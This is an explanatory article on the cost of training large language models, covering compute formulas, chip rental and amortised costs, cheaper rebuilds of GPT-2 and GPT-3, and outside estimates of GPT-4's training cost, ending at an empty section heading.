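# The falling cost of training large language models, and what chip supply says about who could train them

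## What a training cost figure counts

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, and training is the process that sets those numbers. A developer can now match the abilities of a 2019 model for a small fraction of the original cost, while the most advanced models cost far more to train than any model did then. The figures that companies, journalists and governments quote for single models run from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a hundred million. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but a good deal of it comes from which expenses people include.

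Training starts with random parameter values. The program processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Almost all the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do too slowly. Developers therefore use accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and connect thousands of them to work as one machine.

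According to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), accelerators account on average for 44 per cent of the hardware and energy cost of a large training run, the rest of the servers for 29 per cent, the network between servers for 17 per cent and electricity for only about 9 per cent. The breakdown excludes the building and staff.

### Counting the arithmetic

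The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of them. (FLOP per second is a speed, and people often confuse the two.) For language models a short rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains where the six comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters means going back through the network, which takes about twice as many operations as going forward and so adds four more. A model with 17 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 17 billion × 10 trillion, or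 about 10^24 FLOP.

The rule ignores the operations that relate each token to the earlier ones, which grow in number with the length of the text. This omission matters little in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count by Erben and colleagues. A model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count.

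A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters belong in the rule. One with 170 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, takes the same 10^24 FLOP to train as the model above. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute tenfold.

### From FLOP to dollars

Chips do this arithmetic at a known peak speed, but no training run sustains that speed. Parts of the chip wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, puts utilisation at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent.

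With utilisation in hand, compute converts into chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator running for one hour:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula to price the models of two Chinese companies from estimates of their compute. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format usual for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, one chip does about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish it in 29 days.

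The same run costs $1.9 million at 30 per cent utilisation and $1.1 million at 50 per cent. Utilisation can change even on the same chip. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests in which 128 H100s trained a model of 175 billion parameters with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Utilisation rose from 34 to 54 per cent between January and December 2024, so better software alone cut the chip-hours for the same work by more than a third.

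A cost estimate also depends on the number format. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but in the same tests utilisation at the end of 2024 was only 39.5 per cent in the 8-bit format, so the actual gain in speed was closer to 50 per cent. An estimate that combines the 8-bit peak with utilisation measured on 16-bit work therefore understates the cost of a run.

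The formula also works backwards, from chip-hours to FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, as reported by the trade news site PPC Land, give the example of a model that took 370,000 H100-hours and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures imply a utilisation of about 49 per cent. Erben and colleagues note that when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the chip-hour method and the parameter rule usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. That is a fair margin for judging a stated cost, so a reconstruction 50 per cent above a company's own number doesn't show that the number is wrong. A tenfold gap does need an explanation, which is usually that the two sides have counted different things.

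### Three prices for one run

The $2 in the example is a round figure for rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per H100-hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53. At those prices, the 700,000 chip-hours would cost $1.9 million and $2.5 million, respectively. This is the rental-price cost, which is easy to calculate because the rate already includes the landlord's electricity, network and profit.

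A company that owns its chips pays no rent, and for such a company the better measure is the amortised cost: the part of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus energy. Accelerators lose value mainly because better ones arrive. Cottier and colleagues assume a fall of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 28 per cent, and charge each run for the loss during its chip-hours:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

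Patel and Nishball put the full price of a server with eight H100s, including network and storage, at $250,000 in August 2025, or about $31,000 per chip. Under the formula, that comes to $1.15 per chip-hour, or $0.81 million for the run. Epoch AI's figures imply that each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws at most 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the whole run adds less than $80,000, which brings the amortised cost to about $0.9 million.

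More detailed models of the cost of ownership give similar figures. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, with prices from July 2026, gives $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its H100s ($0.8 million for the run). Patel and Nishball had assumed $1.42 the year before ($1.0 million). All of these estimates somewhat understate the owner's cost, because they count only the hours the run used, and chips also lose value while they sit idle between runs.

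The last method counts the purchase price of the whole cluster. A thousand H100s at $31,000 each cost $31 million, which is 22 times the rental-price cost at $2 an hour and about 35 times the amortised cost. The purchase cost depends on how quickly the buyer wants to finish the run. Using 250 chips lowers it to about $8 million but lengthens the run to almost four months, while using 4,000 chips raises it to about $125 million and shortens the run to a week. The rental-price and amortised costs hardly change, because the chip-hours stay the same. Across real models, Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs were 10 to 100 times as high as amortised costs, and that rental-price costs were about twice as high as amortised costs on average.

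Which of these figures applies depends on how an organisation could get the chips. An organisation with $1.4 million to spend could have rented the example run, provided that somebody else had already bought a thousand connected H100s and was willing to rent them out for a month. An organisation that could not count on renting, for example because of export controls or because larger customers had booked everything, would have needed the $31 million. The amortised cost comes closest to what the run cost a company that already had the chips, but it is little help in judging whether a newcomer could have done the same.

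### The final run and everything before it

The figures so far cover the cost of one successful training run. Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that produced the version a company released, excluding the experimental runs used to prepare for it. Development cost also includes the experiments, failed runs, data and staff.

How much more a model costs to develop than its final training run depends on what is counted. For models up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, and that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost of the four models they examined. Denain and Wu worked from company accounts instead. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and the final runs of its released models took 9.6 per cent of it. The shares at the Chinese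 developers MiniMax and Z.ai, calculated from their stock-market filings, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. If the $1.4 million run took a similar share of its developer's research and development compute budget, that budget would be roughly $6 million to $15 million.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the compute used to develop one model, using evidence from 2020 to 2022 models. Denain and Wu divided spending on final runs by everything a company spent on research compute over a year, including basic research and models it never released. They also measured dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP would probably be larger.

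These companies spend less on staff than on compute, but staff costs are still substantial. By Epoch AI's reading of the filings, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in half a year. A company's total compute bill is a poor measure of what it cost to train a model, because it also covers running finished models for customers. One example is the $5.6 billion that the American developer Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, a figure Forlini (2026) reported from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

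If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from publications, rumours or the finished model could skip much of the search and reach the same result for far less than the leader paid. Followers would then also put a larger share of their compute into final runs, but there is little evidence that they do. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not, and MiniMax's would also fall to about 12 per cent if its video models were excluded.

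A follower can also train on the output of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that a developer should count the training of its own teacher models, since otherwise it could make an expensive project look cheap by reporting only the last step. They would exempt open resources that anyone can download for free. Erben and colleagues, who wanted to measure ability rather than expense, would leave out the compute used to produce machine-written training data, because such data can be reused in any number of other runs. For judging who could have paid, Casper and colleagues' approach is better whenever the developer had to build the teacher itself. If the developer only bought the teacher's answers, the relevant cost is the price of those answers.

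### A fixed ability gets cheaper, the frontier gets dearer

Changes in every term of the cost formula have tended to lower the price of a given ability. Better methods and data reduce the FLOP a model needs to reach that ability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Better software raises utilisation, as in the tests on the H100. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. On the trend that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation, a dollar of hardware buys five times as much compute after five years, not counting any improvement in methods. Developers behind the leaders also benefit quickly. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI expected the best models' abilities to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer.

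Frontier models, the most compute-intensive or most capable of their time, became more expensive to train because their developers put the savings and a great deal of new money into larger runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016. The compute used in such runs grew about 4.2 times a year, which Epoch AI has broken down into more chips (1.7 times), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). The first two multiply to about 2.6, close to the growth in cost. This makes sense because a developer pays in full for extra chips and extra weeks, but gets at least some of a faster chip's extra computation at no extra cost.

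Spending has kept rising. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that figure too covers far more than training. Final training runs don't always grow from one model to the next. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more once experiments are counted, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

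## GPT-2 and GPT-3 rebuilt for a fraction of the original cost

Measuring how fast a fixed ability gets cheaper requires a model that people have rebuilt at different dates. GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (2020, 175 billion parameters), both from the American developer OpenAI, meet this requirement. OpenAI never published what either model cost to train, so each comparison starts from an outsider's estimate. The calculated fall in cost depends on that estimate as much as on the cost of the later rebuild.

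### Lambda's $4.6 million for GPT-3

The usual figure for the cost of training GPT-3, $4.6 million, comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 article by Chuan Li, chief scientist at Lambda, a company that rents out accelerators. Li started from 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount the parameter rule gives for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. He assumed that an Nvidia V100, the chip OpenAI had used, does 28 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At that speed, a single V100 would need 355 years, or 3.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour. That hourly rate, which Li described as the lowest on the market, was Lambda's own price.

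The assumed chip speed is the weakest input to Li's estimate. Li took the V100's peak in 32-bit arithmetic and doubled it for 16-bit numbers. But the chip also has circuits for multiplying matrices, with a peak of 112 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and Li doubted that training could get their full benefit. The estimate in effect assumes 25 per cent utilisation of that peak. At 40 per cent, the same calculation gives $2.9 million.

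Li told TechTalks, in *The GPT-3 economy*, that the calculation was "extremely simplified", because nobody can train GPT-3 on one chip. Its parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes of memory at four bytes each, and the largest single GPU of the time held 48 gigabytes. Training it in a month would have taken about 4,300 connected V100s. Microsoft provided OpenAI with such a cluster. Someone else with $4.6 million in 2020 would first have had to find a provider with thousands of connected V100s available to rent.

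Later reports repeated the figure without these qualifications. Four years later, Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported Lambda's suggestion that GPT-3 "cost over $4.6 million to train", and misstated the model's size as 175 million parameters instead of 175 billion. Li had calculated what a customer would pay at Lambda's prices, which is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Microsoft spent.

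### MosaicML's offer of the same quality for $450,000

In September 2022 MosaicML, a start-up that sold software and computing services for training models, announced that a model of GPT-3's quality now cost about $450,000. Most of the technical case rested on a formula that researchers at DeepMind had published earlier that year. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token in text it has not seen:

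predicted loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind fitted the other five values to the results of several hundred training runs. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. By this formula, GPT-3 was too big for the amount of text it was trained on, so a developer could reach the same loss with less computation by training a smaller model on more text.

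Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs* (a different Li), did just that. They proposed 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 2.071, against 2.078 for GPT-3. The parameter rule gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 65 per cent less than GPT-3 took. The tenfold fall in cost then splits into two factors:

$4.6 million ÷ $450,000 ≈ 10.2 ≈ 2.9 (less compute) × 3.6 (cheaper compute)

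The second factor includes a rise in the hourly price of a chip. MosaicML timed its runs on 256 Nvidia A100s, the successor to the V100, which have a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and reported utilisation above 40 per cent on that kind of cluster. At exactly 40 per cent, the 30-billion-parameter model needs 244,000 chip-hours, so $450,000 implies about $1.84 an hour. That is 23 per cent more than Lambda's hourly price, but the newer chip was 2.8 times as fast at its peak and utilisation was 1.6 times what Lambda had assumed. Some of the gain therefore comes from Lambda's cautious assumption about utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the V100 estimate would be $2.9 million, and the fall would be 6.5-fold.

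For a buyer, the change in scale mattered at least as much as the price. MosaicML's 256 chips would finish training in about 40 days, while 256 V100s running at Lambda's assumed speed would have needed almost 17 months to train GPT-3.

Venigalla and Li said openly that "GPT-3 quality" was a projection and that they were still training the model when MosaicML made the announcement. A formula predicted nearly the same loss for their model as for GPT-3, and the difference of 0.007 is surely smaller than the formula's own error. They were also advertising. The post invites readers to sign up for a demonstration and compares the price with the results of a poll of social media users, about 60 per cent of whom had guessed more than $1 million.

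Those 60 per cent were not far off. Databricks' *MPT-30B* describes the model that MosaicML finished in June 2023, shortly before Databricks bought the company. It has 30 billion parameters, as planned, but it was trained on 1.05 trillion tokens. This took 1.89 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 60 per cent of GPT-3's compute and 1.7 times what the offer had assumed. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on six of nine tests that OpenAI had reported in 2020. MosaicML was then charging $2.50 per A100-hour, and at the 46 per cent utilisation it achieved, the whole run on A100s would have cost a customer about $0.9 million. This is double the advertised price and a fifth of Lambda's estimate. The figure probably overstates the cost of matching GPT-3, because the extra training also gave the model advantages over GPT-3, such as handling texts of 8,000 tokens and programming much better.

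MosaicML did not have a secure supply of chips either. It moved the run between several A100 clusters over two months as hardware became available, and finished on 256 newly arrived H100s. Each H100 did 2.44 times the work of an A100 but cost twice as much to rent, so H100s initially cut the cost of the same training by only 18 per cent.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to less than $50

GPT-2 is small enough for one person to rebuild repeatedly, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has done so. His *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) puts the original training cost at $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His sources are a Reddit thread and a model card, so the estimate is rougher than it looks.

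The later runs all used a single server with eight H100s:

| Run | Hours | Chip-hours | Cost | Result against GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c, July 2024 | 24 | 192 | $672 | same size of model, limited tests |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 12 | 96 | $288 | slightly better |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3.04 | 24 | $73 | 0.2585 on CORE (GPT-2: 0.2565) |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 2.02 | 16 | $48 | 0.2571 on CORE |

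Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) describes a strict reproduction, in which Karpathy trained a model with GPT-2's full parameter count using llm.c, a program written from scratch in a low-level language. He acknowledged that his evaluations were not comprehensive. The nanochat project has a looser aim, letting contributors change the model's design as long as the result performs as well as GPT-2. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) reports that when the project was released in October 2025, a server cost $24 an hour and the training run took half a day.

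Since January 2026, a training run has counted as matching GPT-2 if it scores above 0.256525, the score of the model OpenAI released, on CORE, which combines 22 tests, mostly of knowledge and simple reasoning. Time spent on evaluation isn't counted. This standard is easy to check, but the margins can be small. The March run passed by less than 0.001, while two runs in February differed from each other by more than 0.002. The tests probably also favor the newer models. Karpathy's January run was trained on FineWeb-edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value, and such text should help more with exam questions than with, say, continuing a short story, which was what people admired in GPT-2.

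From $43,000 to $73 is a factor of 589 in seven years. That makes 2.5 times a year, or a yearly fall of 60 per cent, as Karpathy also calculates. To divide it between hardware and everything else, compare how much peak speed a dollar rented at each date. Karpathy calls the 32 units chips, but Google's $8 rate in 2019 paid for a board of four chips with a combined peak of 420 × 10^12 FLOP per second. An H100 at $3 offers 989 × 10^12. A dollar therefore rented 6.3 times as much peak speed in 2026, an improvement of 1.3 times a year. The remaining factor of 94, or 1.9 times a year, covers better methods, better data and any gain in utilisation. (Reading the 32 units as single chips would raise the hardware factor to 25 and lower the rest to 23.)

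The H100 runs avoid this problem because the chip stays the same. Chip-hours fell almost eightfold between July 2024 and January 2026, and all of that must come from software, methods and data. They fell by another third in the next five weeks. According to Karpathy's *nanochat* page, using 8-bit numbers for part of the work and larger batches of text cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, and switching to a different dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut it to 2.02. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, says the record was 1.65 hours by the middle of March, which is about $40. This pace can't be typical, because the first version of nanochat was deliberately plain and contributors began with easy improvements, many of which another project, modded-nanogpt, had already found.

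### ARK Invest's 70 per cent a year

In 2023 ARK Invest, an American investment manager whose funds hold technology shares, announced that training costs were falling by 70 per cent a year and expected that rate to hold through 2030. Its evidence was the two GPT-3 figures, $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. That drop works out at 69 per cent a year over two years, close to ARK's figure, but 64 per cent over the actual 2.3 years between Lambda's post and MosaicML's.

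The bigger problem is that both numbers are projections by companies selling computing services. One is based on a pessimistic training speed, and the other is for a model that nobody had finished training. If we use the finished MPT-30B as the end point instead of the offer, the cost fell fivefold in three years, or 42 per cent a year. That is likely too low, for the reason given above, but it shows how much the 70 per cent figure depends on the choice of end point.

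ARK Invest has also changed its rate several times. In an earlier article, it estimated that training costs were falling tenfold every year, based on an image-recognition network that cost about $1,000 to train in 2017 and $10 in 2019. In a later one, it put the decline at 75 per cent a year and attributed roughly half of it to hardware. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* shows the firm still using 75 per cent in 2026. Neither case here quite supports the even split, since faster and cheaper chips account for about 29 per cent of GPT-2's fall in cost and 35 per cent of GPT-3's, counted in doublings.

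Small differences in the yearly rate of decline lead to large differences in cost by 2030. If a cost of $450,000 in 2022 fell by 70 per cent a year, it would be about $3,600 in 2026 and $30 in 2030. If it fell by 60 per cent a year, the rate for GPT-2, it would be about $11,500 in 2026 and $295 in 2030. A cost of $0.9 million in 2023, falling by 60 per cent a year, would be about $1,500 in 2030.

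At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, $30 buys 11 hours on an H100, or about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If hardware keeps improving on the trend that Cottier and colleagues use, $30 will buy 3.6 times as much compute in 2030, or 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is not much more than the 4 × 10^19 that nanochat now needs to match GPT-2. For ARK to be right, developers would have to reproduce GPT-3's abilities with about 5,600 times less compute than OpenAI used. Better methods and data would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.4 a year for ten years, compared with 1.9 a year for GPT-2, a figure that includes any gains in utilisation.

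ARK's forecast is ambitious but not absurd, and it may come true on tests of simple reasoning. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and some are well above 2.4 times a year. Matching GPT-3's factual knowledge looks harder. With that much compute, a model of 1 billion parameters could train on about 9 billion tokens, 3 per cent of the number GPT-3 trained on, and it can't recall facts missing from its training data. Whether the forecast comes true will depend a good deal on what people agree to call GPT-3 level.

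### Why copying costs less than inventing

When Karpathy published the $672 run, StartledWatermelon, a commenter on an online forum, objected that the price valued Karpathy's own time at zero dollars an hour, and guessed that GPT-2's developers had cost at least ten times as much as its training. furrypony2718, who had started the thread, answered that the figure represented the eventual cost of a technology, at the far end of a learning curve, not its cost when first developed.

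Labour is a large part of the cost even when someone copies an existing model. In 2019 a newcomer who had never used TPUs rebuilt the largest GPT-2 on chips that Google lent for free, and estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took around 200 hours. At $50 an hour, that work is worth $10,000, which is 137 times the price of the January 2026 run. For frontier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, Cottier and colleagues put staff costs in the tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the chips.

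The rebuilders also skipped much of the original trial and error. In 2019, OpenAI had to find out which learning rates and batch sizes work for a large language model, and it could not be sure that a larger model would be worth the money. Karpathy started with a published design and a score to beat. MosaicML's factor of 2.9 came from a formula that DeepMind had derived from hundreds of training runs, and the $450,000 does not include the cost of those runs. Nanochat's fastest runs used free datasets from Hugging Face and Nvidia, which had already selected the data.

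Finding improvements costs money even for a model this small. Karpathy tests ideas on a smaller model that trains in about five minutes, using about $2 of server time, and warns that some improvements that work there fail on the full model. Forty of these trials cost about $80, more than the $73 January run. He also lists many ideas that did not help, so developing the model must have cost several times $73, before counting labour.

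GPT-2 is also a favourable case because it fits in one server. Another commenter in the forum thread, KallistiTMP, pointed out that in large clusters, traffic between servers becomes the bottleneck, and chips fail often enough that the operators need software to detect faults and restart the run. Venigalla and Li give an example from Meta's logs for OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size. After an interruption, 1,024 chips sat idle for about half an hour while the program found its place in the training data again. This wasted about 500 chip-hours, more than twice what Karpathy's entire 2024 run used.

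## GPT-4: "more than $100 million" against outside reconstructions

OpenAI never gave a cost for GPT-2 or GPT-3. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at that model's cost the following month. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that he was speaking at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event on Thursday 13 April. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at MIT, interviewed Altman, who joined remotely, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. People had been speculating that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. According to Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, someone asked Altman about this figure, and he answered that the actual cost was higher but did not elaborate.

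So the $100 million came from the question, and Altman added only that it was too low. He set no upper limit and did not define the cost. He may have meant the final training run alone, or the experiments and salaries as well. He may have been thinking of rent or of the price of the machines. It is even unclear whose money he meant, because OpenAI trained on Microsoft's chips. (OpenAI owned hardly any accelerators of its own even in 2024, as Epoch AI notes.)

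Five days after that answer, Fortune (2023) wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million", treating a lower limit as an estimate.

### The leaked figures

OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor the hardware it used. Most of what outsiders believe about both comes from Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), an article for subscribers of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They said only that their information came "from many sources". The details leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin almost at once, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) and Longport (2023) reported them the next day.

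Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* reproduces the passage on cost. According to the passage, OpenAI reportedly used about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation, and the run would have cost about $63 million at $1 per A100-hour. That total is slightly higher than these inputs imply, since running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $54 million to $60 million.

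The utilisation figure adds no evidence, since it is the FLOP divided by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed in that time. The model's reported design is a better check. The Decoder lists 13 trillion training tokens and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. By the parameter rule, 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 13 trillion tokens give 276 billion active parameters. Two experts supply 222 billion, which leaves 54 billion for the parts of the model that every token passes through. Sixteen experts plus those 54 billion make 1.83 trillion parameters, close to the reported total of 1.8 trillion.

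The numbers are consistent with one another, so they are unlikely to have been carelessly invented, but they could still be wrong. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which gives nearly the same total for a different design. SemiAnalysis later revised its own account in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), keeping the FLOP and the duration but reducing the number of A100s to about 20,000. That lowers the cost at $1 per A100-hour to between $43 million and $48 million. It also raises the implied utilisation to between 40 and 44 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the leaked explanation that repeated hardware failures had kept utilisation very low.

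Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave similar figures in a speech in March 2024. According to Chiang's transcript, he said that a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters took "3 to 5 months or so" on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. Nvidia sold the chips, so Huang was in a position to know. But he prefaced the figures with "apparently", and they resemble the leak too closely to count as separate confirmation. Five months would mean about 91 million chip-hours, about 50% more than the top of the leaked range.

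Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate "low-precision". It calculated this from the hardware and the training time, and it uses the same 90 to 100 days as SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between them is weak evidence. The developer Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least 10^25 FLOP, because its weaker predecessor did, which implies at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. But Inflection may have based its estimate of GPT-4's size on the same leak. An error of 20 per cent in the compute would affect the cost estimate much less than the choice of price does.

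### From chip-hours to $78 million and $40 million

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) puts the cost of GPT-4's training compute at $78 million, an estimate Epoch AI made for Stanford from rental prices. In their paper on training costs, Cottier and colleagues say they looked for the rate that the most likely cloud provider, here Microsoft, charged for the chip near the date of training. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, because large customers negotiate well below the list price. If the estimate rests on the leaked chip-hours, $78 million implies $1.30 to $1.44 per A100-hour. In that case, the gap between the SemiAnalysis and Stanford estimates comes from the assumed rental rate, and neither organization knew what OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft.

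However, a newcomer with $78 million could not have trained GPT-4 in 2022. Renting 25,000 A100s for three years at $1.37 an hour each costs $900 million. To pay for only the three months of training, OpenAI needed either a partner to pay the rest or enough other work to use the chips for the remaining time.

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised cost, which they put at $40 million for GPT-4, including energy. Their published inputs are enough to rebuild the estimate approximately:

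- An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. They multiply by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which gives about $30,600 per chip and $766 million for 25,000. Their own figure for buying the cluster is $800 million.
- Their yearly fall in value of 28 per cent starts in August 2020, three months after Nvidia launched the A100. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so it must have started around May. By then each chip would have been worth $17,400.
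- For 57 million chip-hours, the middle of the leaked range, the amortised cost is $17,400 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10, or about $37 million. Electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

The paper questionably assumes that an A100 lost 43 per cent of its value before training began, in less than two years. Its own price table shows a drop of only 17 per cent, to $12,500, by 2022. Starting from that price, the same calculation gives $54 million before electricity. The cost to someone who bought the chips shortly before the run would have been closer to this figure.

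For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 0.3 to 4 times the amortised estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The range for the purchase price is narrower, at 0.5 to 2 times, or $400 million to $1.6 billion. They also tested their methods on two models whose developers had published costs. For Meta's OPT-175B, the developers' log implies $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. If the methods underestimated GPT-4's final run by the same proportions, it would have cost $103 million based on the rental estimate or $113 million based on the amortised one. For the other model, BLOOM, the rental method overestimated the cost, giving $2 million for a final run that probably cost about $1.2 million.

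### Experiments and staff

Even taken at face value, estimates of $40 million to $78 million don't contradict Altman, because they all cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues extended their estimate to the whole development of GPT-4 by multiplying the compute of the final run by 2.2, the median of their range. They had no information from inside OpenAI and inferred the multiplier from other projects. The developers of OPT-175B had estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and about 63 per cent of the compute for BLOOM went into smaller versions of the model. With the 2.2 multiplier, the amortised cost of GPT-4's hardware rises to $90 million.

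For staff, they started from the 284 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20 per cent of a full-time job on the model and earned about $330,000 a year, including shares in the company. That comes to roughly $19 million for each year of work. The estimate depends most on the guess about working time, since their range runs from 5 to 80 per cent.

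*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper, attributes 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra to research staff, 47 to 67 per cent to hardware and 2 to 6 per cent to energy. (In a later version of the paper, the top of the hardware range is 64 per cent.) If $90 million was 47 to 67 per cent of the total, GPT-4 cost $134 million to $191 million to develop. The upper end is probably too high, because the largest staff share is Gemini Ultra's. Leaving out the staff shares lowers the range to $118 million to $148 million.

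| What the figure covers | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | Cottier and colleagues | $40 million |
| Final run, A100s at $1 an hour | Metaverse Imagen | $63 million |
| Final run, estimated rental price | Stanford HAI | $78 million |
| Hardware for the final run and experiments, amortised | Cottier and colleagues | $90 million |
| Hardware, energy and staff for the whole development | calculated from their shares | $134–191 million |
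| Purchase of the cluster | Cottier and colleagues | $800 million |

Altman's answer is therefore consistent with the lower estimates if he meant development cost, which a chief executive might naturally have in mind when asked what a product cost. He could also have meant the final run alone, priced at the rates ordinary customers paid. MosaicML's prices came to about $1.84 per A100-hour in 2022 and $2.50 in mid-2023. At those rates, the leaked chip-hours would cost $99 million to $110 million and $135 million to $150 million, respectively.

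His answer is therefore a poor basis for calculating how much compute GPT-4 took. Dividing $100 million by $1 an hour gives 100 million A100-hours, nearly twice the leaked number, and the error could be larger if the $100 million included salaries. Stanford HAI's chapter on research and development calls Altman's figure the "training cost" of GPT-4 and doesn't mention that it might cover more than Stanford's own estimate.

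### The same run on H100s

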